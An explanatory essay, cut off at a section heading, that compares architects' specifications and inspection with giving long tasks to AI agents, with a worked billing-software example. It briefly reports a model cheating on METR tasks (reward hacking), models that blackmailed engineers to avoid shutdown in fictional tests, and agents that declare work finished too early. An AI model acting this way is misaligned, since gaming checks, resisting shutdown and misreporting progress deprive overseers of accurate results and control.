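# Building Specifications and Inspection as Guides to Directing AI Agents

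## How designers came to direct builders they did not watch

Architects and engineers use drawings, written specifications and inspection to direct building work that other people carry out. A specification states the materials, methods, qualities and tests that a drawing cannot show. Designers in Europe and North America gradually came to depend on these tools between the fifteenth century and the early twentieth, as they stopped running building sites in person. People who give long tasks to AI agents are now in a comparable position, because they say what they want, go away, and judge the result when they come back.

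The designer in this comparison is whoever decides what to make and must judge the result, whether an architect, an engineer, or the person who sets an agent's task. The builder is whoever carries out the work. An agent is a builder only by analogy, and the analogy is closer in some respects than in others.

### Building by word of mouth

In the Middle Ages, a master mason or master carpenter usually both worked out the design and directed the work on site, mostly by talking. In *Craftsman to Draftsman*, a short essay on the origins of construction drawings, Carpo (2013) describes medieval craftsmen as thinking and inventing as they worked, within a loosely defined programme. Carpo argues that nobody in the fourteenth century could have built a Gothic vault from drawings, because no drawing of the time could explain how to cut a stone in three dimensions, and stonecutters did not learn their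 trade from scaled drawings. Most drawings went to clients, to show them roughly what they would get.

Carpo allows an exception for Greek and Roman builders, who copied some mouldings from full-size templates. Medieval masons similarly drew details at full size on plaster floors that survive at York and Wells. These drawings could guide a master on site but not a crew in another town. Writing was used mainly in contracts, where money was at stake, and the English Crown sent trustworthy men to view its works and vouch for the spending.

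Leon Battista Alberti, an Italian scholar and architect, proposed a different arrangement in his treatise *On Building*, written around 1452. His architect conceives the building, records it in drawings and models, and hands these to other people to build. The drawings must contain the whole building and nothing else, and the workers add nothing of their own. If the finished building departs from the drawings at any point, it is no longer the architect's. Carpo explains the idea with a distinction from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who separated arts in which artists make the work themselves, such as painting, from arts in which they write a script for others to perform, such as orchestral music. Alberti wanted building to move from the first group to the second.

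Alberti's contemporaries would not build that way, partly for a technical reason. Alberti asked for plans, elevations and side views drawn to scale so that workers could take dimensions from them, but nobody could properly define such drawings geometrically until the theory of parallel projection, some three centuries later. The larger obstacle, on Carpo's account, was custom. Workers were used to making decisions and to taking instructions face to face on the site, where they could argue back. Alberti's rule had them follow instructions from an absent designer, which took away both the decisions and the person they would have asked. Carpo names no crew that refused, so this is a historian's general judgement about the period and not a documented dispute, but it fits his description of how craftsmen worked.

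The rule eventually became standard, and it now underlies the architectural profession and much of its law, even though no set of drawings can settle everything about a building. The change took centuries and depended on builders as much as on architects.

### One builder, one price

In London before the Great Fire of 1666, most clients hired and paid craftsmen directly. After the fire, most of the city's building work went to craftsmen who took contracts, usually by trade, with a bricklayer building the walls and a carpenter the floors and roof. A surveyor measured each craftsman's work and calculated the payment. Much could therefore be left vague at the start. If the client wanted a thicker wall halfway through, the bricklayer built it and the surveyor measured the extra brick. The designer often had to get the trades to turn up in the right order.

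In the alternative, known in England as "contracting in gross," one builder undertook the whole work for one price. The practice spread in the early nineteenth century. Clients liked knowing the cost, but many architects distrusted the arrangement. A builder who had won the job with a low price had a strong incentive to recover the difference by using thinner timber and worse mortar, and he now controlled all the trades.

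Thomas Cubitt, a London carpenter, set up a firm in 1815 that suited the new arrangement. He put bricklayers, plasterers, smiths and other tradesmen on a permanent payroll instead of subcontracting to independent masters. This gave him control of the timetable, but he had to pay a large wage bill every week even when no one had commissioned a building, so he began building whole streets on speculation to keep his workers busy.

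*Contracts and the Evolution of Architectural Practice*, a discussion between Spencer, Norwood and Wickersham, two historians and a practising lawyer, follows the same movement in the United States. Early in the nineteenth century, American architects were already writing contracts that released the client's money in stages, such as when the basement was built, when the first floor was framed and when the roof was on. For quality, they often relied on the phrase "workmanlike manner", which Norwood says meant the way everybody else was doing it. Until the second half of the century, "contractor" was a lawyer's word for anyone who performed a contract. By 1900 it meant a building contractor, and in most American cities large projects were normally built by a single firm that took responsibility for the whole building at a set price and on a set schedule. George A. Fuller's company did this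 across the country. Spencer says architects were slow to notice how much money and power they had given up along with the grubby and risky parts of the work.

Architects' plans and specifications became more detailed as the kind of builder changed. Wickersham's early example is Harvard's Sever Hall, which Wickersham dates to around 1885, although the building was finished by 1880. The office of the Boston architect H. H. Richardson produced plans, sections, elevations, perhaps a few further details, and a ten-page specification. An architect today would regard that set as a design still in development. By 1900, according to Wickersham, architects were issuing enormously detailed plans and specifications, because a general contractor would bid competitively on them and carry the risk of a fixed price and schedule.

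Suppose a specification asks for "good oak" and five firms bid. A careful firm prices the oak that the architect probably has in mind. A less careful or more cunning firm prices the cheapest timber that anyone could defend as good oak, and wins the job with a lower total. Competition therefore tends to select the builder who interprets every vague phrase in the cheapest way. Once the contract is signed, the parties argue over who pays for anything the documents left out. The architect and the honest bidder both have a reason to close these gaps before the bidding, because otherwise the honest bidder loses to the cunning one or has to raise its price to cover the unknown.

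Specifications grew longer because of bidding, and also because buildings around 1900 contained more to describe. Wickersham points out that buildings were turning into assemblies of industrial products and no longer resembled the ones next door. Spencer warns against reading the older, shorter documents as naive, because they came with unspoken obligations that could bind as firmly as a modern contract. For example, Richardson's builder at Sever Hall was Norcross Brothers of Worcester, Massachusetts, a large general contractor that built many of his designs and knew what he expected. Ten pages were enough for that firm, but a stranger working for a fixed price would have needed another hundred to spell out those expectations.

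By then designers controlled distant sites through drawings, specifications and inspection. The drawings showed the shape of the building and where each part went. The specification listed the materials, the quality required and sometimes the method of work, and a trade in handbooks grew up to help architects write specifications. Designers then inspected the work to check that the builder had followed both. Architects no longer told workers what to do next, but they still visited the site and acted as referee between client and contractor, which could mean admitting to a mistake in their own drawings.

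### Agents, harnesses and long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal without anyone specifying each step. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text, including computer code, to produce more of it. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* says more briefly that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

In each round of the loop, the model receives the task and a record of what has happened so far, and produces one action, such as a command to open a file or run a test. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats, perhaps thousands of times, until the model reports that it has finished or the software stops it. The surrounding software, called the harness, gives the model its tools, memory, checks and stopping rules. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems,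 calls it a scaffold, and in its own tests limits the time and the amount of text the model may use.

A long task is work that would take a skilled person hours or days and that nobody watches throughout. Its parts must also depend on one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* excludes work that anyone could split into independent pieces, such as a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

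People leave agents alone for such work partly because there is too much activity to watch. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October 2026. That is about 46 hours of activity for a person to follow in a workday of perhaps eight or ten hours. More than two thirds of the researchers averaged a daily peak of four or more agents running at once. OpenAI is an extreme case, with a median use of $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices. Still, anyone who watched even one agent from start to finish would lose most of the time delegation was meant to save.

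OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A designer who goes home for the weekend gives up the chance to intervene as well as to watch, unless the harness lets the agent stop and ask.

### How long a task an agent can finish

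The usual yardstick is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, has agents attempt them, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the chance that the agent succeeds is roughly

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures how hard the task is for a person and has nothing to do with how long the agent runs. Nor does 50% mean a coin toss on every attempt. With GPT-5, on tasks close to its horizon, METR found that about a third succeeded every time, a third failed every time and the rest varied, so a second run often changes nothing.

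Horizons have grown very fast. At the start of 2026 the longest on record was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about twelve hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval was so wide because METR was running out of long tasks. Only five of the 228 in its suite took people sixteen hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. By June, cheating had also made horizons hard to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 if it left those runs out, and more than 270 if it counted them as success. METR did not endorse any of the three figures. This kind of cheating, in which an agent passes a check in a way that defeats the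 check's purpose, is called reward hacking.

METR then added much longer tasks and published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because few people have been timed doing them. A reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), partly shows how much this matters. It found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions about the human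 times, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a "week" could be two days or more than two weeks.

Results from ordinary work are much lower. The Rundown AI reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, without human intervention. These figures were up from 23% and 13% in March, though researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to estimate how long a task can be for an agent to succeed 80% of the time. Faisal reports the estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

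Part of the gap between sixteen minutes and a working week comes from requiring success 80% of the time rather than 50%. A curve of METR's type drawn through OpenAI's two October figures falls so gently that it reaches 80% only for tasks of about a quarter of an hour, which is Naam's number. The same curve passes 50% at a little over two hours, still far short of a week. The rest of the gap probably comes from the tasks. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can score, and METR notes that agents do worse on messier work. In newer tasks that call for judgement, METR asked models to design evaluations that its staff could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful.

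For someone setting a task, the 50% figure is a guide to what is worth attempting, and the 80% figure is a better guide to what might be accepted after a light check. A designer can also partly reduce the difference between METR's tasks and OpenAI's by making a messy job more like a well-specified one.

AI agents are in a position similar to that of the bidders of 1900. METR compares an agent in its tests to a new hire or a freelance contractor who has skill but little or no knowledge of the project. It observes that most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. An agent has learned the general customs of programming from its training, so telling it to work in a "workmanlike manner" gives it some guidance, but it can't be assumed to know the customs of a particular company.

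### The billing program

In an invented example, a water company sends bills to 400,000 accounts. The program that turns meter readings and tariffs into bills is old, still in daily use, and written in a language that few of the staff can read. The company's billing manager, who is the designer here, assigns an AI agent to rewrite it in a modern language. The agent has a copy of the old program and an archive of past bills, and can write and run code on a separate machine. It cannot send bills to customers. It starts at six on Friday evening and works unattended for about 30 hours. The manager sees the result on Monday.

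Those 30 hours are the agent's running time. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so if this one works at three times human speed, the job would take a skilled programmer about 90 hours, or more than two working weeks. That is longer than the length at which the best agents succeed half the time on METR's tidy tasks. The job is also one long task, unlike calculating 400,000 bills, which is one small task repeated. The program's rules depend on each other, so a change in how it treats an estimated reading can alter a refund three months later.

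The archive gives the manager a record of what the old program actually charged, which is far more than most architects ever had to refer to. But the staff have their own ways of handling odd accounts, and nobody has written all of them down. If a mistake affected one account in a thousand, 400 customers would get wrong bills, and a quick look at a few dozen bills on Monday morning would very likely miss it.

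## Deciding what to fix and what to leave to the builder

A designer who will be away during the work has to choose what to specify in the documents and what to leave to the builder. Nobody has managed to specify everything, for buildings or for software, though doing so sounds safest.

### Why the documents run out

Nelson Goodman's distinction between painting and orchestral music depends on the idea of a notation, such as a musical score. The score has to give every performer the same unambiguous instructions, even when the composer is absent or dead. As Carpo points out in *Craftsman to Draftsman*, it also needs performers who have already learned a great deal that it doesn't teach, such as how to hold a violin bow. Goodman doubted that architecture quite qualified, and remarked in *Languages of Art* (1968) that modern buildings are too complex to build entirely from notation.

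Carpo points out that under Alberti's rule, which requires a building to be a faithful copy of the architect's drawings, the architect would have to draw every atom of it. Nobody does, so architects must stop somewhere, and it isn't obvious whether the drawings should settle the door knobs, the blinds, the colour of the carpets and the make of the electrical outlets. Some architects have argued that changing the glass in a glass façade makes it a different building, yet no drawing can show what is special about one make of tempered glass. Specifications settle some of what drawings leave out, and Carpo says people settle the rest by improvising, persuading, bullying and haggling. Mies van der Rohe controlled nearly everything at the Seagram Building in New York, with the help of his patron Phyllis Lambert, but most architects keep some control only through constant daily effort, which complete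 drawings were supposed to make unnecessary. Architects therefore use drawings to design things that they know no drawing can control, which Carpo calls the "Albertian paradox".

David Pye, an English furniture maker and teacher, drew the boundary more practically in *The Nature and Art of Workmanship* (1968). He defined design as what words and drawings can convey for practical purposes, and workmanship as what they cannot. A designer could probably describe how the edge of a table should feel under the hand, but it would take pages, and a good maker would get it right without them, so for practical purposes the feel of the edge is workmanship. The boundary therefore depends on the maker's skill and on how much the designer is willing to write.

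### What the trade supplied

When an American architect of the early nineteenth century wrote "workmanlike manner" into a contract, he left whatever the contract didn't specify to the trade. The phrase says almost nothing by itself. It worked because the bricklayers of a town already laid bricks in much the same way, had seen one another's walls, and could tell a court whether a particular wall was up to standard. The client therefore didn't have to spell out hundreds of decisions about how thick to make the mortar, how to turn corners and what to do in a frost.

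However, the phrase covers only the usual result. *Precision in Architectural Production* (McVicar, 2016) examines the documents behind six architectural details, including a 2003 plasterboard ceiling in a Chicago campus building by the Dutch firm OMA. The designers wanted the ceiling to look crude, and they had to control the crudeness precisely. A crew following its habits would presumably have finished the boards neatly. A designer can leave the usual result to the trade but has to spell out anything that should be different, even if it should look worse.

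How much to spell out also depends on who is building. In his *Handbook of Specifications* (1859–60), the English architect Thomas Donaldson wrote that great detail may not be necessary with builders "of high established character", but that with a stranger, or someone of doubtful reputation, the architect "cannot be too elaborate or cautious". NBS, a British publisher of standard specification clauses, quotes this advice in a history of specifications.

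Donaldson worried that a builder the architect didn't know might not understand what the architect expected, or might not care. A detailed specification deals fairly well with ignorance but does much less to prevent bad faith. Donaldson complained that public boards took the lowest price from anyone and relied on a strict contract and an elaborate specification to make up for it, which still left "a wide door" open for fraud and bad work.

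An AI agent is a stranger mainly in the first sense, because it is new to the company. Reward hacking is the closest it comes to bad faith, and longer instructions may not prevent that, just as they may not stop a dishonest builder.

### Whether software has anything to build

This advice assumes that one party designs and another builds. Programmers have argued for decades that software doesn't work that way, and if they are right, the comparison between agents and builders may not hold.

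The best-known version comes from *What Is Software Design?* (Reeves, 1992). Reeves argues that engineering work produces documents and that, if these are complete, a separate manufacturing team can build the product from them repeatedly without further help from the designers. In a software project, only the source code, the text that programmers write, is complete in this sense, so the source code is the design. Compilers and linkers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, do the building quickly and at almost no cost, so on this view programmers are designers and the software industry has no construction workers.

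Reeves admits he may not be able to prove this, but he thinks it explains habits that otherwise look like incompetence. Programmers revise or rewrite even small pieces of code during testing. No modern manufacturer would tolerate a rework rate of over 100%, but designers routinely do that much rework when improving a draft. Programmers also test far more than they prove, because when building is free, the easiest way to check a design is to build it and test it.

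In *The New Methodology*, Fowler (2000) puts design at about 10% of the cost of a bridge and construction at the rest. In a large software project, according to an estimate Fowler takes from Steve McConnell, writing the code and testing its parts make up only 15% of the work. Even if all testing counts as construction, design is still half of it. Fowler concludes that people should be very wary of the engineering metaphor. Fowler had also argued in a 1998 magazine column that users sign off their requirements and then change their minds, because it is very hard to picture a computer system before using it. A design fixed completely in advance is therefore often for the wrong system.

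If all this holds, a manager who tells an agent to write a billing program is treating it as a second designer with a brief note to work from, rather than as a builder with drawings to follow.

Reeves's contrast is weak in how it describes other fields, because it assumes a construction team can work from complete documents without further word from the designers. That may be true of a factory making its thousandth car, but according to Carpo it has never been true of a building site. Masons decided how to cut the stone, and Norcross Brothers, working from ten pages for Sever Hall, must have settled a great many details that an architect today would draw. An agent writing code makes design decisions, as those builders did. Reeves refutes the idea that a builder merely executes a design, but people who directed builders for a living did not hold that idea for long.

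On a wiki page titled *The Source Code Is The Design*, Walden Mathews raises a different objection, that a software project produces several loosely connected documents and it seems wrong to pick out any one as the design. Mathews still regards the source code as the product for practical purposes.

The difference in how much a mistake wastes is harder to dismiss. A wrong wall wastes bricks and weeks, while anyone can delete a wrong program. That is a good reason to specify less and try sooner, provided that someone is there to look at each attempt. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes what happens when people take this too far. A rough prompt gets work started at once, but then someone has to review the output, explain what they meant, ask for changes and look again, and that person's judgement becomes the only test of whether the result is right. If a task takes 30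 hours and its only reviewer sees the result on Monday, each round takes several days and most of that person's attention.

### The Symphony trial

The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez goes further than Reeves in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026). She argues that a specification precise enough to produce a working program reliably ends up as code, or as English so formal that it might as well be code. Writing one saves no work, and a shorter specification gives unreliable results.

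Her test case is Symphony, an OpenAI program that assigns tasks to coding agents and tracks them. OpenAI published it with a specification and invited people to have their own agents build it in any programming language. The specification is one sixth the length of the accompanying version written in Elixir, and Gonzalez found that a good deal of it was thinly disguised code. It lists the fields of data records. It gives a formula for the wait before retrying a failed task, which starts at ten seconds and doubles with each attempt, up to a default limit of five minutes. In places it sets out whole procedures in pseudocode, which is program text written for people to read.

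Gonzalez gave Symphony's specification to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked it to write a version in the programming language Haskell. The result had several bugs, which Claude fixed when she pointed them out. Symphony still didn't work after the error messages stopped. When she gave it the sample task of creating a blank repository (an empty folder with version tracking), the agent it launched ran silently without making progress. She doesn't expect a more detailed specification to fix this. YAML, a common format for configuration files, has an extremely detailed specification and a set of tests, yet most programs that read YAML don't fully follow the specification.

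This was one attempt with one agent in early 2026, so it shows that such a build can fail but is little evidence of how often. Haskell is also less common than the languages agents know best. Gonzalez answers that an agent that struggles with Haskell cannot be generalising reliably beyond its training. That is fair, but it matters less to a designer who can choose a common language.

The one-sixth figure can also support the opposite conclusion. Claude had no Elixir program to translate, only a document a sixth as long. It filled in enough of the rest for the program to run, though it did some of this badly. Length is a crude measure of content, but much of what Claude wrote must have come from what it had learned about how such programs usually work.

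Gonzalez illustrates the absurdity of a complete specification with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which an empire makes a map as large as itself. Carpo uses the same map when he imagines a digital model that duplicates every aspect of a building. They are both right that a document that determined everything about a program would be the program, but a designer seldom needs such a document. Many different billing programs would satisfy the water company, and the specification only has to ensure that the agent builds one of them.

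Suppose the instructions leave 100 independent choices open, and the agent's habits give an acceptable answer to each one 98% of the time. The chance that all 100 are acceptable is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If the designer settles 80 of them correctly in advance, the chance for the remaining 20 is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If the designer settles none, but the agent's habits are right 99.8% of the time, the chance is about 82%. Real choices are neither independent nor equally important, so these figures are only an illustration. Still, a partial specification is worth having, and a designer can write less for an agent with better habits. The designer can improve on these odds by first settling the choices that the agent's habits are most likely to get wrong.

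O'Reilly recommends different amounts of detail for different kinds of work. For a small, well-bounded task, a goal, a few examples, a list of what is out of scope and clear acceptance criteria are often enough. Work that transforms data by definite rules, such as billing, benefits from much more detail. Exploratory work benefits from less, and it is better to set boundaries for it than outcomes. Extra text can also do harm, because models become less reliable as their input grows. If someone adds old plans, outdated design documents and partly valid examples, the agent can no longer distinguish current requirements from historical notes. For example, a billing manager who attaches twenty years of tariff memos for context may make the instructions worse.

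### How people brief a colleague and a machine

*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which users struggled to tell language models what they wanted, even in small and fairly well-defined tasks. Users normally try a prompt, look at the output and adjust the wording. That is impractical when the output arrives hours or days later, so they have to foresee the ambiguities instead. Earlier research on crowdsourcing, in which people give small jobs to strangers online, had found similar difficulties. The people setting the jobs often began with only a vague idea of what they needed and discovered it by looking at wrong results. Workers had to guess what was wanted when the instructions were sparse, and were overwhelmed when they were dense.

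Petridis and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 16 of the company's engineers, researchers and designers to choose a project that would take a few months and write two briefs for it, one for a new human colleague and one for a competent AI system with the latest models. Participants had 20 minutes for each brief, and the order varied. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the human.

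The briefs also differed in content. Those for humans gave a direction and a reason to care about it, and often asked the reader questions. In the briefs for the AI, all 16 participants specified the outputs in detail, half said which sources to use, and several required the AI to stop and report at set points. One participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, when a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Another feared that it would take "the easiest possible route" and declare the job finished too early. A designer who had written strict daily check-ins for the AI added that it should otherwise feel free to explore, which nobody thought a human needed to be told.

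This is close to Donaldson's advice, with twice as many words for the party less likely to understand. But the participants had used AI systems extensively, and it was the AI that lacked background on them and their work.

The study records what experienced users believed an AI needed. Nobody ran the briefs, so it provides no evidence that 346 words produced better work than 175 would have. The lengths also varied widely between participants, and the 20-minute limit kept them shorter. Participants had Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 in mind, which newer models have since overtaken. Habits formed on weaker models may now lead people to over-specify, just as an architect who has been cheated once writes longer clauses for every builder afterwards.

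### What a model has in place of a trade

A bricklayer learned what was usual from a master, other bricklayers and clients' complaints. A model learns it from the code in its training data, and the company that makes the model then trains it further to behave in particular ways.

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. One of the new version's five core values, care, includes following relevant professional norms and doing work people can rely on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This is very close to requiring work to be done in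 a "workmanlike manner". OpenAI also retired most of its detailed rules about style, so it too leaves more to the builder, in this case the model. It acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the Spec that describe two ways a model can go wrong. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its users did not foresee. A model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. The Spec asks the model to raise the overlooked consequence and let the person decide. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the discussion of letter and spirit but objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader can learn from them what to do in a hard case. A builder's judgement is most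 valuable in such cases.

Publishing a norm does not ensure that a model follows it in unfamiliar work. Anthropic has studied how far training carries over to such work, with mixed results. In earlier tests, models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that after older Claude models were trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, their own misbehaviour on one such test fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting under pressure. Training directly on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits.

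In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a related result when they had models study documents about a Model Spec before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which Spec they had studied. The models were a little like two apprentices who see the same jobs but have learned different reasons for doing them that way.

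In December, however, Lindsey (2026) wrote for another Anthropic team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May experiments show that well-chosen training can carry over widely, but Lindsey's assessment is a reason not to assume that it has.

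This research concerns ethical conduct, so it bears only indirectly on professional habits, which models have practised far more. Still, it suggests relying on an agent's habits mainly for tasks similar to those where someone has already found them reliable. Naming functions in a modern language is such a task, but interpreting a decades-old billing rule probably isn't. Habits are also specific to a model version, so a company that has learned what it can leave unsaid to one model has to find out again when it switches to the next. The new model is not yet the equivalent of Donaldson's builder of established character.

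### Ten billing decisions

The water company's manager has Friday afternoon to decide what goes into the instructions. For each decision, the manager considers what a good programmer who had never heard of the company would do, and how much harm a wrong choice would cause. If the ordinary choice would be acceptable, or easy to change later, the manager leaves it to the agent. If an outsider might easily choose wrongly and the manager knows the answer, the manager specifies it in the instructions. The remaining decisions matter, but the manager doesn't know the answers yet, so the agent has to ask.

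| Decision | Sorted as | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Round each line of a bill to the penny, or only the total | Fix: each line | Both are common, but only one matches past bills |
| How to charge when the tariff changes during a billing period | Fix: split the period by days | The company has told customers it does this |
| Which programming language and database to use | Fix: those the staff already use | The staff will have to maintain the program |
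| Layout of the file that goes to the printing firm | Fix: unchanged | The firm's machines reject any other layout |
| Names in the code and its division into files | Leave | Any competent arrangement will do |
| Order in which the program works through the accounts | Leave, if the run ends by 5 a.m. | Only the finishing time affects the company |
| Wording of error messages that only staff see | Leave | Staff can change it later at little cost |
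| The old program charges both the outgoing and the incoming customer for the day of a move | Ask | It could be a fault or a policy |
| When an estimated reading proves too high, some customers got refunds and others got credit | Ask | The manager knows of no rule |
| Some past bills fit no rule in the old program | Ask | Staff may have adjusted them by hand |

The company should decide how its bills are rounded, even though rounding looks like a detail for the programmer. Three charges of £12.334 come to £36.99 if the program rounds each line, and £37.00 if it rounds only the total. A penny on each of 400,000 bills is £4,000 every time the company sends them out. The company should also choose the programming language and database, though these look even more like decisions for the agent. An agent would probably make a respectable choice, but it could be one that nobody at the company can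 maintain. The participant in the Google DeepMind study had the same worry about a database.

The charge for moving day could lead an agent into either of the errors described in OpenAI's Spec. The agent could follow the old program to the letter and copy what may be an overcharge into the new one, or it could correct the charge and so change the company's prices without telling anyone. The manager would want to hear about it before either happened, but nobody will be answering questions on Saturday. The instructions therefore need to tell the agent how to handle everything in the "ask" group temporarily, by doing what the old program did and listing the affected accounts for Monday. Bills that staff adjusted by hand may have no old rule to copy, so the agent can only list them.

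The manager can also shorten the "ask" group before leaving. Someone in the complaints office has probably explained the moving-day charge to angry customers for years and could settle the question in a five-minute phone call on Friday.

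## Showing what is wanted with drawings, models and examples

A designer who has decided what to specify still has to convey it to someone who isn't present. Designers have done this by pointing to an existing building, teaching the steps that generate a shape, drawing the building to scale, or sending a full-size template. Each method specifies some things exactly and leaves others to the builder. People who set tasks for AI agents now use close equivalents of all four.

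### "Like, or better"

An exemplar is an existing thing that the new work must match or better. In *The Dynamic of Design*, Byng (2016) used English wills and contracts from the later Middle Ages to study how patrons told masons what they wanted. Even parishes made very specific demands, often by naming a recently built church nearby. The mason could usually walk there and look. One exception was a chapel and school at Wainfleet in Lincolnshire, modelled on a gatehouse some 140 miles away in Surrey, which the carpenter probably travelled to see.

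Patrons could also manage without an existing building to copy. In 1452 the parties to a contract for the roof of St Bene't's in Cambridge described it in words with remarkable accuracy. But naming a building as the model settled hundreds of shapes and sizes at once, including many that neither side would have thought to list.

A contract of September 1434 for the church at Fotheringhay, in Northamptonshire, describes the work partly by example and partly by dimensions. Commissioners for the Duke of York hired William Horwood, a local freemason, to add a nave, aisles and tower to an existing choir. The Oxford Society's *Some Remarks upon the Church of Fotheringhay, Northamptonshire* (1841) prints the contract with notes comparing it with the building. Horwood had to make the nave 80 feet long and as high and wide as the choir. The aisle windows had to match the choir's "in all poynts", but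 without "bowtels" (slender round mouldings). The buttresses had to end in pinnacles like the choir's but be larger and stronger. For the tower the commissioners mostly gave dimensions, including walls six feet thick and an interior 20 feet square. Horwood also had to do any other work such a building needed, even if the contract didn't mention it.

Horwood copied a choir from the late fourteenth century, so some of the mouldings and the piers look several decades older than the rest. These old-fashioned details came from the choir because the contract has no clause about style. He also departed from the contract in places. For example, the flying buttresses have no battlements, and each side has four arches instead of the five specified.

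The west window, the part most criticised in the 1841 notes, was built to a written rule that it rise as high as the great arch of the tower and be as wide as the building allowed. Horwood complied "to the very letter", which made the window much too broad for its height. That is a Victorian judgement of a medieval window, but it points to an advantage of exemplars. The commissioners had seen the choir windows and knew what they were asking for, but nobody had seen a window made by the written rule.

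The choir fell into ruin after the Reformation. Anyone who wants to know what "in all poynts" meant now has to work it out from fragments, as the Oxford Society did with the edge of one old window that still had its slender shaft. An example therefore needs to last as long as anyone may have to consult the instructions that refer to it.

Asking for something better than the exemplar causes a different problem. In the 1470s the builders of Magdalen College, Oxford, had to provide windows as good as or better than those at All Souls College. *2021 Travel Grant Account* (Robinson, 2021) found that Magdalen's windows were significantly shorter than those at All Souls. They apparently lost height in a compromise after another mason advised on the height of the cloister below. The builders also left out a crossbar that the college had wanted, perhaps because the library was already losing light.

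According to *'Like, or Better'*, an article on the same contracts, "good" in such documents referred to a building's function and visible design details, with no mention of religious or political symbolism. On that reading, leaving out the crossbar broke a specific request but sensibly protected the quality that mattered to the library's readers. The builders could make that choice only because they knew what library windows were for.

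### Teaching the steps

In 1486 Matthäus Roriczer, a German master mason, published a booklet on how to design a pinnacle, the small pointed turret on top of a Gothic buttress. The mason starts with a square the size of the pinnacle's base and joins the midpoints of its sides to make a smaller square, turned 45 degrees. Doing the same inside the second square gives a third. Each square's sides are 1/√2 times as long as those of the square before, so a 12-inch base gives squares with sides of about 8.5 and 6 inches. A few more steps with compass and straightedge complete the ground plan, including the outline of the shaft. The mason then draws the elevation by stacking lengths taken from the plan. German writers call this *Auszug*, or "pulling out".

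The steps need no measurements, so they give the same proportions at any size. Masons could still use round numbers. About thirty years later, the Heidelberg architect Lorenz Lechler drew large and small window bars with lengths of 7 and 5 units, a ratio of 1.4, which is within about 1% of √2.

Gothic conventions, on this view, governed the steps of a design more than the final shape. At each step the designer chose which lines to keep, so two masters with the same training could design very different buildings. An apprentice could learn this by watching, but it was hard to explain in a letter. Classical conventions governed the proportions of the finished building. Alberti favoured fixed whole-number ratios, which a writer can state in a sentence and illustrate with a simple picture. In the sixteenth century, illustrated books by Serlio, Palladio and Vignola spread Italian architecture across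 Europe. Classical designs were easier to send partly because their rules described the finished building.

Konrad Hecht, a German scholar writing around 1970, disputed the geometrical account and argued that Gothic builders worked with modules and numbers. Measuring a finished tower may not show which method its builders used, since a 1% difference is hard to detect in masonry. Roriczer's booklet is firmer evidence that at least some masons designed in geometrical steps.

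A designer can also write out a calculation for an agent in steps, as OpenAI's Symphony specification does with its formula for retry delays. The steps cover cases nobody has listed, but a mistake in an early step affects everything after it, and the designer may not see the results until the work is done.

### Drawing to scale

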